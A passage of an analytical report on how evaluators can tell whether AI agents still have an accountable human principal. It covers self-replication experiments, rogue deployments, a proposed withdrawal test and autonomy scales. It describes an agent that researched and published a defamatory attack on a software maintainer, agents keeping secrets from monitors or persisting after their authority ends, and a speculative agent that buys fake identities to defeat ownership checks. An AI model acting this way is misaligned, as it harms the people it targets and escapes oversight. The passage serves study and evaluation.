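The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) cites a more serious limit from the study itself. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, so anyone who switched off that server would have stopped the spread. A line of copies would be hard to halt if it didn't depend on such a server, which would require a model that can direct the copying and is small enough to run on the devices.

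Zhou and Freeman also suggest defences, one of which is to push the reproduction number below one, as with an epidemic, so that the line dies out, according to the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The reproduction number is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. In the birth–death example it is $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$, so raising the takedown rate by just over a quarter would bring it below one.

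#### Copies inside an AI company

An agent might also persist without leaving its developer's computers. METR examined this risk in a 2026 report on rogue deployments, in which AI systems operate inside a company for purposes the company has not approved. In a podcast episode about the report, Wiblin says small rogue deployments are now a practical security issue for AI companies rather than a purely theoretical one. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, agreed and found several that a model could exploit. He also found leading models "comically bad" at some of the necessary steps, including keeping secrets from the AI systems that monitored them. A company can switch off a rogue deployment on its own machines once it finds it, so the risk depends mostly on whether the company detects it.

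#### The missing takedown rate

These tests give some indication of how fast copies might appear under favourable conditions, but much less of how fast people would remove them. Palisade's chain and the Anthropic trials measured how many machines the copies reached, which doesn't show how many copies would still be running a month later if the machines' owners were trying to remove them.

Income is the other large gap. RepliBench came closest to filling it, with its simulated donors, but the agents in the business experiments earned far less than they cost. A line running on stolen computers can do without income, but it lasts only if the owners don't notice, and each theft gives someone a reason to investigate. A line that rents its computers gives the host no reason to investigate, but it has to pay. An evaluator who wants to know whether a line would last has to test copying together with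 either theft and cleanup or rent and earnings.

### Worms

Computer worms, which copy themselves from one computer to another without human input, show that a program can persist without being an agent. Conficker appeared in 2008 and was still on large numbers of computers more than ten years later, long after its makers had stopped using it and despite an international effort to remove it. It met the criterion of persistence about as well as any software has. But it followed a fixed routine, could not take on a task, and failed on machines its makers had not planned for.

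Zhou and Freeman distinguish ordinary malware from the kind they studied, which could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. Even an AI worm might use that ability only to spread, in which case it would have a much narrower range of behaviour than the trading and bookkeeping agents that the other criteria describe. Simpler programs persist too, such as a nightly backup job that runs for years after the company's last employee has left. An evaluator who finds a program still running therefore has to check whether it can plan and carry out tasks.

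### A withdrawal test

In a test environment, an evaluator can avoid the problem of dating the end of an agent's authority by setting the date. The environment must have simulated hosts, simulated money and no internet access. The evaluator gives the agent an ordinary job, lets it work for a week or two, withdraws its authority at a recorded time, and checks what is still running after an hour, a day and a month. Unlike in a shutdown drill, nobody tries to stop the agent at first.

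Evaluators should vary the method of withdrawal between runs, because agents may respond differently to each. In some runs, the evaluator tells the agent directly that its work is over. In others, a credential lapses without comment, the owner stops replying, or the agent reads in a routine email that the owner has died. An agent that stops when told to but carries on when its owner goes quiet is the kind most likely to keep running after a real principal is gone, even though it isn't disobeying anyone.

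The evaluator should also leave the agent's server and accounts working in half the runs, to test whether the agent tends to continue when continuing is easy. In the other half, the evaluator should cut them off to test whether the agent can find replacements.

After an hour, the agent may only be finishing a job it had already begun, which is often what an owner would want. After a day, overnight schedules and automatic restarts have had time to bring it back. A month is long enough for a rent payment to fall due and for a small line of copies to die out, if it is going to. At each time, the evaluator records which programs the agent or its descendants are running, what memory and keys remain in storage, what the survivors have done since the withdrawal, and who has paid for it.

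An evaluator can tell an agent from a worm by making a change that a fixed routine could not handle, such as altering the procedure for renting a server, and giving the surviving systems a small new task. If they adapt to the change and complete the task, they are still working as agents.

A second stage adds a takedown rate, which other tests lack. The evaluator removes copies at random at a known rate, say 0.4 per copy per day, and counts how many new ones appear. With the rates in the birth–death example, a line from one copy has about a 21% chance of lasting a month. An evaluator who ran the test five times would therefore see all five lines disappear about 31% of the time and might wrongly conclude that the agent can't persist. With 20 runs, the chance that all the lines disappear falls below 1%.

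Because month-long tests are expensive, evaluators may want to shorten them, but running fewer kinds of withdrawal for the full month is safer than speeding up the clock. A faster clock gives the agent a clue that its environment is artificial, and RepliBench showed that some models behave differently once they notice. Evaluators also need to check the environment from outside throughout the test, since OpenAI's agents had internet access that OpenAI had not intended them to have.

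## Telling a hidden principal from no principal

In a withdrawal test, the evaluator knows who the agent's principal is. Outsiders who find an agent on the open internet often don't know of any principal and have to work out whether there is one.

### What a failed search shows

A single document can show that an agent has a principal. A hosting contract might be enough, if the customer who signed it is alive and confirms that the agent is theirs. Outsiders can't show by searching that an agent has no principal, only that nobody has found one yet, because the person may be somewhere nobody looked.

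A failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the agent has a hidden principal, and $d$ the probability that the search would find such a person if there were one. If the search finds nobody, the probability that a hidden principal exists becomes

$$P = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Nearly every agent today has a principal, so $p$ should start high, at perhaps 95%. If a search that would find six out of ten hidden principals finds none, the probability falls only to 88%. If the search would find nine out of ten, it falls to 66%. Lowering it to 5% would require a search that finds about 99.7% of hidden principals, which is far beyond what most investigators could manage.

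Investigators can more easily tell whether an agent still has a principal when they know who the last one was. Suppose court records show that an agent's owner died without heirs, that nobody bought her business, and that the only known key was in her safe. She might have sold a copy of the key privately, but investigators have a positive reason to think the principal is gone. They can rarely get such evidence for an agent of unknown origin.

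### Blame, deterrence and remedies

A hidden principal may have ordered the harm or failed to supervise the agent, and either would be a reason to blame them. If the agent has no principal, the blame may belong to whoever released it years ago, or to nobody.

The difference also affects deterrence. The threat of liability can't discipline software, so penalties have to work by giving people a reason to supervise their agents. If the authorities treated every untraced agent as ownerless and stopped looking for a principal, people could easily escape responsibility by hiding.

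When an agent has a hidden principal, the right remedy is usually to find them. Investigators can follow payments or ask a court to make the hosting company identify its customer, and the court can then order the principal to stop the agent and pay for the damage. If the agent has no principal, investigators have to stop its copies themselves and compensate victims from whatever money it holds.

Mistakes in either direction are harmful. If the authorities wrongly decide that an agent has no owner and delete its server, a hidden owner with a backup could restart it the same day. The owner might also be innocent and have lost property without a hearing. If the authorities wrongly assume that there is an owner, they may spend months looking for an owner who has died while the agent keeps running.

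### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word attack that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

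Shambaugh described the attack on 12 February in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). He did not know who owned the agent. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents that people install on their own computers, and he wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down. The next day the agent was still active on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers work, and Shambaugh reported that nobody had claimed it.

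GitHub's records showed the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. The Shamblog treats this as good evidence that the agent acted autonomously. It is not evidence about whether the agent had a principal, since an agent can also work through the night for an attentive owner. The agent's own comments didn't help much, because in one it described guidance from its operator but also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself.

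About six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the operator and described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Most of the operator's messages were very short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

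On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The operator is not equally to blame in the first two cases, but the agent had a principal in both.

That principal is still hidden. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists two deployers, "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and MJ Rathbun itself. Someone who read only the second name could easily conclude that the agent had no principal.

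The four criteria would have given different results before and after the operator's statement:

| Criterion | On 12 February | After the operator came forward |
|---|---|---|
| Controls its own resources | Unknown, since anyone might have held the logins | Not met, because the operator ran the machine and chose the models |
| No human can halt it | Unknown, since nobody had identified a person who could | Probably not met, because the agent went quiet on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down |
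| Self-funding | No sign of income | Probably not met, because the operator reported no income and supplied the models |
| Persists after deployment ends | Unknown, since nobody could date the end of deployment | Not met, because the operator knowingly kept it running |

The agent's situation barely changed between 12 February and the statement, but outsiders learned more about it. An evaluator who had to answer yes or no on 12 February might have taken "nobody knows who can halt it" to mean "no human can halt it", and wrongly classed the agent as having no principal. Evaluators therefore need to be able to answer "unknown".

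Even the later results are uncertain, because they rely mainly on an anonymous statement and because an agent that becomes inactive on one website may still be running elsewhere. An evaluator could also have mistaken a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN for the agent's own source of income. Somebody created it within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, but Shambaugh thinks opportunistic strangers were more likely to have made it.

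### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

MJ Rathbun's operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, which seemed to be talking among themselves. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that only about 17,000 people owned them, or one for every 88 agents.

Wiz, a security company, got this figure through a flaw in the site. Its researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Moltbook's developers had not limited what the key could do, so it gave access to the whole database, including a table of agents and a table of owners with their email addresses and X handles. Wiz told Moltbook, which fixed the flaw within hours.

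The figure shows that a platform's records can link many apparently independent agents to far fewer people. These owners were not especially well hidden, since the site displayed their X handles on its profiles.

It does not show that 17,000 people were directing 1.5 million agents. Anyone could register unlimited agents in a loop, so many of them may have been names that never did anything. An average of 88 agents per owner could also mean that a few people had registered hundreds of thousands while most owners had one. The number of people is uncertain too, because an owner in the table was an account with contact details, and one person could presumably have opened several.

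Some of the agents on Moltbook may have been people. The site had no way to check, and people could post as agents by sending it a simple web request. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that attributed an estimated 54% of Moltbook's activity to humans posing as bots, though he was unsure whether this included people who had only prompted an agent.

The database also contained the keys to every agent's account. Anyone who found them could have taken over any agent, so the owners table recorded who had signed up for an agent but not who was controlling it. Fortune (2026) reports more than 1.6 million agents as of 5 February, but Wiz had counted the owners before then, so dividing one number by the other would be misleading.

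### Several partial principals

One person operated MJ Rathbun and did most of what a principal does. For many other agents, several parties share the role. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions and tools, and a user gives it tasks.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, uses everyday cases to show how hard it is to identify the principal. A customer who asks an airline's agent to book a cheap flight is not its principal, because the agent works for the airline. A novelist whose literary agency uses AI agents to approach publishers is the agency's principal, but not the software's. The paper argues that the providers who control these systems stay "obscured in the shadow" and so escape some responsibility.

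Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, go further and call the identity of the principal indeterminate. Control is spread across the model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and tools, most of which the user can't see or change. Strangers can also influence an agent. They cite a study in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone who didn't own them described the request as urgent. So a record of an agent obeying someone doesn't prove that the person was its principal.

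Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls an agent's developers "shadow principals" because their influence over the agent is persistent and extensive but obscured, even while it supposedly acts for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the same term three months earlier for developers, platforms and advertisers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that a developer has secretly configured to favour shops that share their revenue. Lee thinks agency law has no adequate place for such a developer, but wants to adapt the law's duties rather than abandon the law.

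An agent can have more than one principal, as when three partners who own a shop jointly employ its manager. Agency law allows this if all the principals give informed consent. It is harder to decide how much influence makes someone a principal.

A party that influences an agent is not its principal unless it also has a present right to direct the agent. A company that sells an agent as an online service can change its instructions or switch it off at any time, so it may well hold part of the role. A company that released a model's weights has no such power over the agents people have since built with them. Both companies shaped how their agents behave, but "shadow principal" fits the company running the online service much better.

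An evaluator can ask who currently sets the agent's objective, pays for the agent, may correct it and answers for it. If different people fill these roles, the agent has several partial principals, who may together amount to a whole one. Making a component does not by itself make a company a partial principal. If ten companies each made a component and none of them may instruct the agent or has to answer for it, the agent has no principal.

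The division matters most when the user dies. If the user rented the agent as an online service, a company can still correct it and shut it down, so the agent probably still has a principal, even if the company takes months to notice the death. If the user ran it on a computer at home with free software and downloaded weights, the agent may have no principal left.

Responsibility can also be divided into shares too small to have any effect, even while everyone involved is alive. *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, a set of seminar slides by Giessler (2026), applies the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of "responsibility evaporation" to the Shambaugh case, where the developer, operator and user each carry such a share. This is a good reason to change how the law divides liability, but an agent whose principals escape blame still has principals.

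### False principals

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and accept someone as the principal who isn't. The simplest false principal is a nominee, a person who lends their name to something they don't control. An agent's registered owner might be a student who took $200 to sign a form and has never given the agent an instruction. The student could be standing in for a hidden human principal or for no one.

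Whether the student is a principal depends partly on what the form said. A student who accepted the right to direct the agent and responsibility for it might be a real principal who is neglecting the job, but one who signed away every power and has no keys has only supplied a name.

An organisation, such as the memberless company that Bayern describes, can serve the same purpose. In Hu and Fangting's speculative game, an agent sets up an empty decentralised organisation and lists it as the community that governs the agent.

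In the last move of the game, an agent gets around a fictional standard that requires every agent to have a verified human owner and a named heir. The agent buys identity credentials on the grey market and hires people through online labour platforms to pass the biometric checks. It attaches the credentials to a new wallet and names the invented person as its heir. When its real owner dies, ownership passes to this invented person, whose identity the agent controls. The registry then shows a verified owner with all the right paperwork, but nobody can meet that owner because the person doesn't exist.

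Hu and Fangting conclude that no identity check can permanently stop fraud, because each improvement makes a false identity more valuable. They are probably right, but an imperfect check can still make fraud difficult enough to be rare. The models that AISI tested in early 2025 failed completely at faking identity documents. But an agent that can pay a willing human to sign doesn't need to fake anything, so nominees are the more immediate problem.

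An investigator who suspects that an agent's supposed principal is only a nominee could ask that person to make the agent do something it would avoid if it were acting for itself, such as transferring all its money to a court. A smaller request would prove less, because the agent might obey it to keep up the pretence that the nominee is in control. If the agent gave up all its money to do this, it would lose much of what the pretence was protecting. Someone who can't make the agent comply may still be a principal who has lost control, so the investigator would also need to look at their legal rights.

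### Proofs of a living principal

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of its accounts. This was a sensible way to rule out casual impostors, but it would have proved only that the claimant could get something posted on the account. Someone who had stolen the password, or the agent itself, could also have done that.

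More formal proofs have similar limits:

| Proof | What it would establish | What it would not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | Someone with a checked identity accepted responsibility for the agent on a certain date | That this person is still alive or able to direct the agent |
| Periodic confirmation | Someone or something with the right key responded recently | That a human responded, or that the human directs the agent |
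| Deposit at risk | Money is available to pay for harm | Whose money it is, or whether anyone is watching the agent |

A signed credential is a digital document in which a person accepts responsibility for an agent, using a key that a bank or public office has linked to their identity. It could settle on its own whether a principal exists, but it becomes less informative with age, and someone may have stolen or sold the key. According to The Regulatory Review, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would similarly require consumer agents to have documented authorisation that the user can revoke.

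Periodic confirmation keeps the evidence of a principal recent by asking the principal to respond at regular intervals. If the deadline comes every 30 days, with two weeks' grace, the death of a principal the day after responding will go unnoticed for about six weeks. Shorter intervals would reveal the death sooner but produce more false alarms. If a living principal has a 1% chance of missing each monthly deadline, about 11% of living principals will miss at least one in a year.

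An agent with a dead principal's key could also answer in the principal's place. A scheduled program could do the same without anyone intending to deceive. Asking the principal to appear in person or on a live video call would make both harder, but it would also burden someone with 88 agents unless one appearance covered them all.

A deposit is money that the principal loses if the agent does harm. Its main advantage is that it can give the principal a reason to supervise the agent. Suppose proper supervision costs $50 a month and reduces the monthly chance of losing the deposit from 2% to 0.5%. Supervision then saves the principal an average of 1.5% of the deposit each month, so it is worth paying for only if the deposit is more than about $3,300. If the principal dies, the deposit remains but deters no one, and an agent with enough money could put up the deposit itself.

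These proofs work better together, but a nominee could pass all of them by signing the credential, answering the monthly call and depositing someone else's money. Lacking them is also weak evidence that an agent has no principal, because ordinary owners currently have no reason to obtain them. Whether the law should presume that an agent without them has no principal is a separate question.

A long record of instructions, each followed by a change in the agent's behaviour, would be better evidence that a person directs it. An investigator could compare the record with logs held by the host or the model's supplier, which the claimant would find harder to alter. MJ Rathbun's operator released some messages and the file that defined the agent's personality. But Shambaugh had logs only of the agent's activity on GitHub, so he couldn't check whether the operator had directed the attack.

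## Combining the criteria into one test

Each of the four criteria can mislead when used alone. A self-funding agent may have an attentive owner, and an agent that nobody can halt may still have someone who is responsible for it. Combining the criteria might give a more reliable test. The criteria are based on Qu and colleagues' account of self-sovereignty, which also combines several properties in its definition.

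### The definition and levels of self-sovereignty

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

- Operational independence: it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it can acquire, manage and spend enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
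- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on different machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep working as conditions change.

They treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and divide it into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
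| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own money, and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down the one machine or account it depends on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines and restart on them with its keys, policies and memory | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear, or conditions change and it can't adapt |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and strategies | No single party |

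Each level adds an ability to the one before, but software can acquire them in a different order. A worm spreads to thousands of machines without earning anything. A trading agent might rewrite its own code every night while running on a single rented server. Assigning either program a single level would hide which abilities it has and which it lacks.

Two of the properties, operational independence and adaptive capability, match none of the four criteria. Operational independence is normal in agents that have principals. Adaptive capability makes an agent harder to stop, but it doesn't affect whom the agent works for.

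Even a Level 4 agent may be working for its developer. Qu and colleagues exclude agents that rewrite their developer's top-level goal, to make the risks easier to analyse. Their definition therefore describes how an agent keeps running, but not on whose behalf it runs.

Ball's summary in Hyperdimensional describes operational independence as the ability of an AI system "to decide what it wants to do", but Qu and colleagues mean only that the agent works without real-time oversight. An agent that closes a company's accounts while the staff sleep is independent in their sense but not in Ball's. A reader who knew only Ball's version could easily but wrongly conclude that every self-sovereign agent has purposes of its own and therefore no principal.

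Hu and Fangting use similar words for a different sequence. Their sovereign agent gets its autonomy from the infrastructure it runs on, such as a blockchain and sealed hardware, and it can have an ordinary principal who sets its objective and collects the profits. If that principal dies, the agent becomes principal-less. It keeps its autonomy, but nobody is accountable for it. The sequence ends with the self-sovereign agent, which is its own principal, holds property and names its own heirs.

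An agent that pays its developer a share of its profits could therefore be self-sovereign by Qu and colleagues' criteria but only sovereign by Hu and Fangting's. The sequence is more useful here than the four levels because it treats losing a principal as a separate step. But the sequence starts with an agent on infrastructure that nobody controls, and a weak agent on a prepaid server can lose its principal without ever having been sovereign. Calling an agent its own principal is also a metaphor under present law.

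### Seven cases

Six of the cases need little explanation:

- The supervised coding agent writes software for a programmer who approves each change.
- The abandoned agent runs on a server whose owner paid five years' rent in advance and then died without heirs.
- The escaped agent has broken out of its test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but still runs on its maker's computers. The maker has not yet ended the test.
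- The profitable agent covers all its costs, and its owner holds the keys.
- The sealed agent is Ines's trading program, which has no stop command and keeps its keys in sealed hardware, after Ines has died without heirs. Its trading profits cover its costs.
- The worm is a program like Conficker, long after its makers stopped using it.

The endowed agent is more complicated. Margit, a retired teacher, sets up an agent to pay for translations of Hungarian children's books. She gives it an endowment whose income covers its costs, and she runs it on the same kind of infrastructure as Ines's program, with no stop command. She authorises it to run for ten years. Her will names a foundation to take her place, with the legal right to change the agent's purpose and a duty to pay for any harm it does. Margit dies and the ten years end. The foundation then tells the agent to stop, but it keeps buying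 translations.

| Case | Controls its resources | No human can halt it | Self-funding | Persists | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding agent | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | The programmer |
| Abandoned agent | Not met: the host can suspend the server | Not met: the host can delete it | Not met: it has no income | Met | None |
| Escaped agent | Not met | Not met | Not met: its maker pays | Not met | Its maker |
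| Profitable agent | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met | Its owner |
| Sealed agent | Met | Met | Met | Met | None |
| Worm | Not met: owners can clean their machines | Met in practice | Not met: its victims pay | Met | None, but it is not an agent |
| Endowed agent | Met | Met | Met, if investment income counts | Met | The foundation |

Some of these answers depend on assumptions. The sealed and endowed agents control their resources only if they hold a currency that no issuer can freeze. They are unstoppable only as long as people are unwilling to change a whole network to stop them. Ethereum's users made a change of this kind after the attack on The DAO. The escaped agent would meet the persistence criterion if its maker ordered the test to end and the agent kept running.

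### Two premises that fail

Anyone who uses the four criteria as a test assumes that an agent meeting all of them has no principal and that an agent failing most of them has one.

The endowed agent is a counterexample to the first premise. It meets all four criteria, but the foundation still has the right to direct it and has to pay for the harm it does. Withdrawing permission doesn't end that responsibility, just as a dog's owner is still responsible for a dog that won't come when called. Calling the foundation a principal matters even when the agent ignores it, because a translator whom the agent has cheated can sue the foundation and collect.

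Now suppose that Margit's will had not named anyone. If a principal has to be someone who fills the role now, the agent would have none, even though its results on the four criteria would be the same as before. Margit can't revise the purpose she wrote down once the agent has run out of children's books, and nobody can hold her responsible for its mistakes. Some people would say that the agent still acts for her, because it is still carrying out that purpose.

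The novel *Daemon*, which Qu and colleagues cite, has a darker version in which a program keeps running after its creator's death and recruits people to kill two programmers who helped launch it. The program may be following his plan perfectly, but he can no longer stop it.

The abandoned agent is a counterexample to the second premise. It has no principal, yet it meets only one of the four criteria. An evaluator who counted criteria would give it the same score as the profitable agent, which also meets only one but has an owner who could quickly redirect it.

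Persistence is the only criterion that every case without a principal meets. This nearly follows from the definition, since an agent that once had a principal can't be without one until that person's authority has lapsed. A possible exception is an agent whose maker gave up all authority at the moment of release, though an evaluator could reasonably count the release itself as abandonment. Persistence is therefore almost necessary for an agent to have no principal, but the endowed agent shows that it is not sufficient.

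Persistence can't serve as a shortcut, because an evaluator can't establish that authority has lapsed and that nobody has taken it over without finding out what happened to the principal, which is what the evaluator was using the test to learn. The other three criteria are easier to check against accounts and permissions, but they mostly show how much anyone could do about an agent if it turned out to have no principal. For example, the host could delete the abandoned agent in minutes, but nobody could do the same to Ines's.

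### Whether every agent has a principal because a human set its goal

Some people would reject any such test, arguing that a human gave every agent its goal. Robotwave's *Much Ado About Autonomy* distinguishes loose autonomy, in which an agent works independently towards an objective that people set, from strict autonomy, in which it sets its own objectives and acts on its own authority. It argues that today's agents have only loose autonomy, because they start with a person's prompt and use credentials in a person's name.

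Robotwave's best example is Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment in May 1999. It received high-level mission goals and worked out the spacecraft's commands itself. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, it rebooted the unit without help from the ground. Robotwave concludes that in space autonomy of this kind, the principal is still at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena.

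That is correct. The laboratory was the principal because it could send new goals and would have had to answer for a lost spacecraft, not because people in Pasadena wrote the goals. If the laboratory had closed during the mission and nobody had taken over, the software would have kept the same goals, but no one could have changed them.

The origin of a goal is a fact about the past and can't change. If it determined who the principal was, no agent could ever lose its principal, even after everyone who had built, owned or used it had died. An agent that invented its own goals could also still have a principal, just as an employee who proposes every project she works on still has a boss.

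The essay's point about credentials is stronger because it concerns the present. The person who pays for the model can usually close the account. This is a good reason to think nearly all of today's agents have principals, but it doesn't show that every agent must have one.

### Rules for combining the answers

An evaluator could require an agent to meet all four criteria, treat any one as sufficient, or give each criterion a weight and set a threshold for the total. The simplest weighted score counts all four equally and flags an agent that meets at least two:

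| Case | All four required | Any one sufficient | Two or more | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding agent | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Has a principal |
| Abandoned agent | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | No principal |
| Escaped agent | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Has a principal |
| Profitable agent | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | Has a principal |
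| Sealed agent | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | No principal |
| Worm | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Not an agent |
| Endowed agent | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Has a principal |

Requiring all four criteria misses the abandoned agent and wrongly flags the endowed one. Accepting any one criterion catches both agents that lack a principal, but wrongly flags the profitable agent, the worm and the endowed agent. The equal-weight score also makes three mistakes. These counts come from deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often each rule would be wrong in practice. Far more real agents resemble the profitable agent than the abandoned one, so accepting any one criterion would probably raise mostly false alarms.

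Better weights would not rescue the score. Let $w_R$, $w_H$, $w_F$ and $w_P$ be the weights for resource control, resistance to halting, self-funding and persistence, and let $t$ be the threshold. The abandoned agent meets only the persistence criterion, so catching it requires $w_P \geq t$. While Ines was alive, her agent met the other three criteria and had a principal, so leaving it alone requires $w_R + w_H + w_F < t$. Together these give

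$$w_P \geq t > w_R + w_H + w_F.$$

Persistence must outweigh the other three criteria combined. A score with these weights flags every agent that persists and no others, so the evaluator could ignore the other three and get the same result.

The sealed agent and the endowed agent have the same four answers, so no weighting or other rule based only on those answers can tell them apart. An evaluator also needs to know whether anyone now has the right to direct the agent and is accountable for it.

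A mixed rule could combine the criteria by requiring some of them and accepting any one of several others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule to choose which systems to survey. A system had to meet all four criteria for agency, at least one of three criteria for impact, and all three practical criteria, such as being available to the public. This makes sense because a system needs all four agency criteria to count as an agent in the index's sense, while heavy search traffic and a billion-dollar developer are alternative signs of importance.

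A similar rule for principal-less agents would require that the system is an agent and that nobody currently fills the principal's role. Any one of resource control, resistance to halting or self-funding could then count as a reason for concern. The two requirements would classify all seven cases correctly, but only because the evaluator would have to determine separately whether each system has a principal.

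The remaining option is a profile, which reports each answer separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) does this for four other characteristics: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It uses the resulting "agentic profiles" to show which governance problems different kinds of agents raise. A profile of the four criteria would also make the remedy clearer. For the abandoned agent, it would show that someone should write to the host, and for the sealed agent, it would show that isolation is probably the best anyone can do.

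A profile is the best choice for an evaluation, because totals discard information and still give wrong answers. However, a profile doesn't give a verdict, which is inconvenient for anyone who has to make a decision, and busy readers may make their own total by counting the criteria an agent meets.

### Autonomy scales that assume a user

Most existing measures of an agent's autonomy assume that the agent has a user, and so do some definitions of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which implies that the agent works for someone.

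#### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the best-known recent scale. Its five levels describe the user as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At Level 1 the user makes the plans and the agent helps on request. At Level 5 the user can only read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step.

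Other researchers have adopted the scale. Staufer and colleagues included only agents at Level 2 or above in their index, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to sort agents that companies build for themselves.

An agent's level on this scale doesn't change when its user dies. The level does help predict what happens next, because an agent that needs approval for important actions will probably get stuck, while a Level 5 agent can carry on. The proposed method for measuring the level can't show whether the agent has a user, because the evaluator supplies the help. The evaluator runs the agent alone, then gives it more and more help until it succeeds at the task. The result is the same whether or not the agent has anyone to help it in real use.

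Other scales make similar assumptions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's scale, in which an agent reaches L3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, use five levels to divide liability between users and developers, with the developers' share growing as users lose control. Soder and colleagues warn that users might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability. The division also gives an injured third party little help if the user is dead and nobody can identify the developer.

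#### Code inspection

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured autonomy by reading an agent's scaffold instead of running the agent. They scored what actions the agent could take, where it ran, how freely its parts interacted, how often it consulted a human and how well people could observe it. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents. Their overall agreement was substantial, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement on what actions the agents could take was only 0.30.

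Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, which the scoring guide reserves for agents that never consult the user. The score reflects how developers configured the software, not whether anyone is present to respond. For example, AutoGen's "always" setting makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay when nobody answers. An agent with both settings would look closely supervised in the code but could keep working after its owner died.

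#### Usage data

Data from deployed agents comes closer to showing whether a person is present. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also more often let it run without approving each action. An interruption is good evidence that somebody was paying attention at that moment.

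The evidence about customers' agents is weaker. Claude classified about 73% of their actions as appearing to have a human in the loop, but Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, partly because a transcript can contain the words of someone who is no longer directing the agent. An abandoned agent that rereads its dead owner's instructions before every action might therefore look supervised. Claude could also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

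Anthropic also can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it may not know how long an agent has gone without a new instruction. That interval would be a more useful measure than the share of actions with a human in the loop. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but all of them were interactive, so it leaves out the agents most likely to be running alone.

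#### Idle time

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) gives each system one score for its behaviour during tasks and another for idle periods, when no user is around, and never combines them. To get a high idle score, a system must remain active after the evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event that could trigger it. Claude Code scored 2.29 out of 5 during tasks and 0.57 when idle. Airi, a companion program, scored 3.71 during tasks and 3.86 when idle.

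Presgraves discloses that those results come from a single rater, who is also Airi's developer. They still illustrate well how self-direction differs from having no principal. Airi has the highest idle score, but it also has a developer who has been observing it for eleven months. An abandoned agent that runs every morning on a schedule its dead owner set would score low, even though it has no principal.

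### What an evaluation report should record

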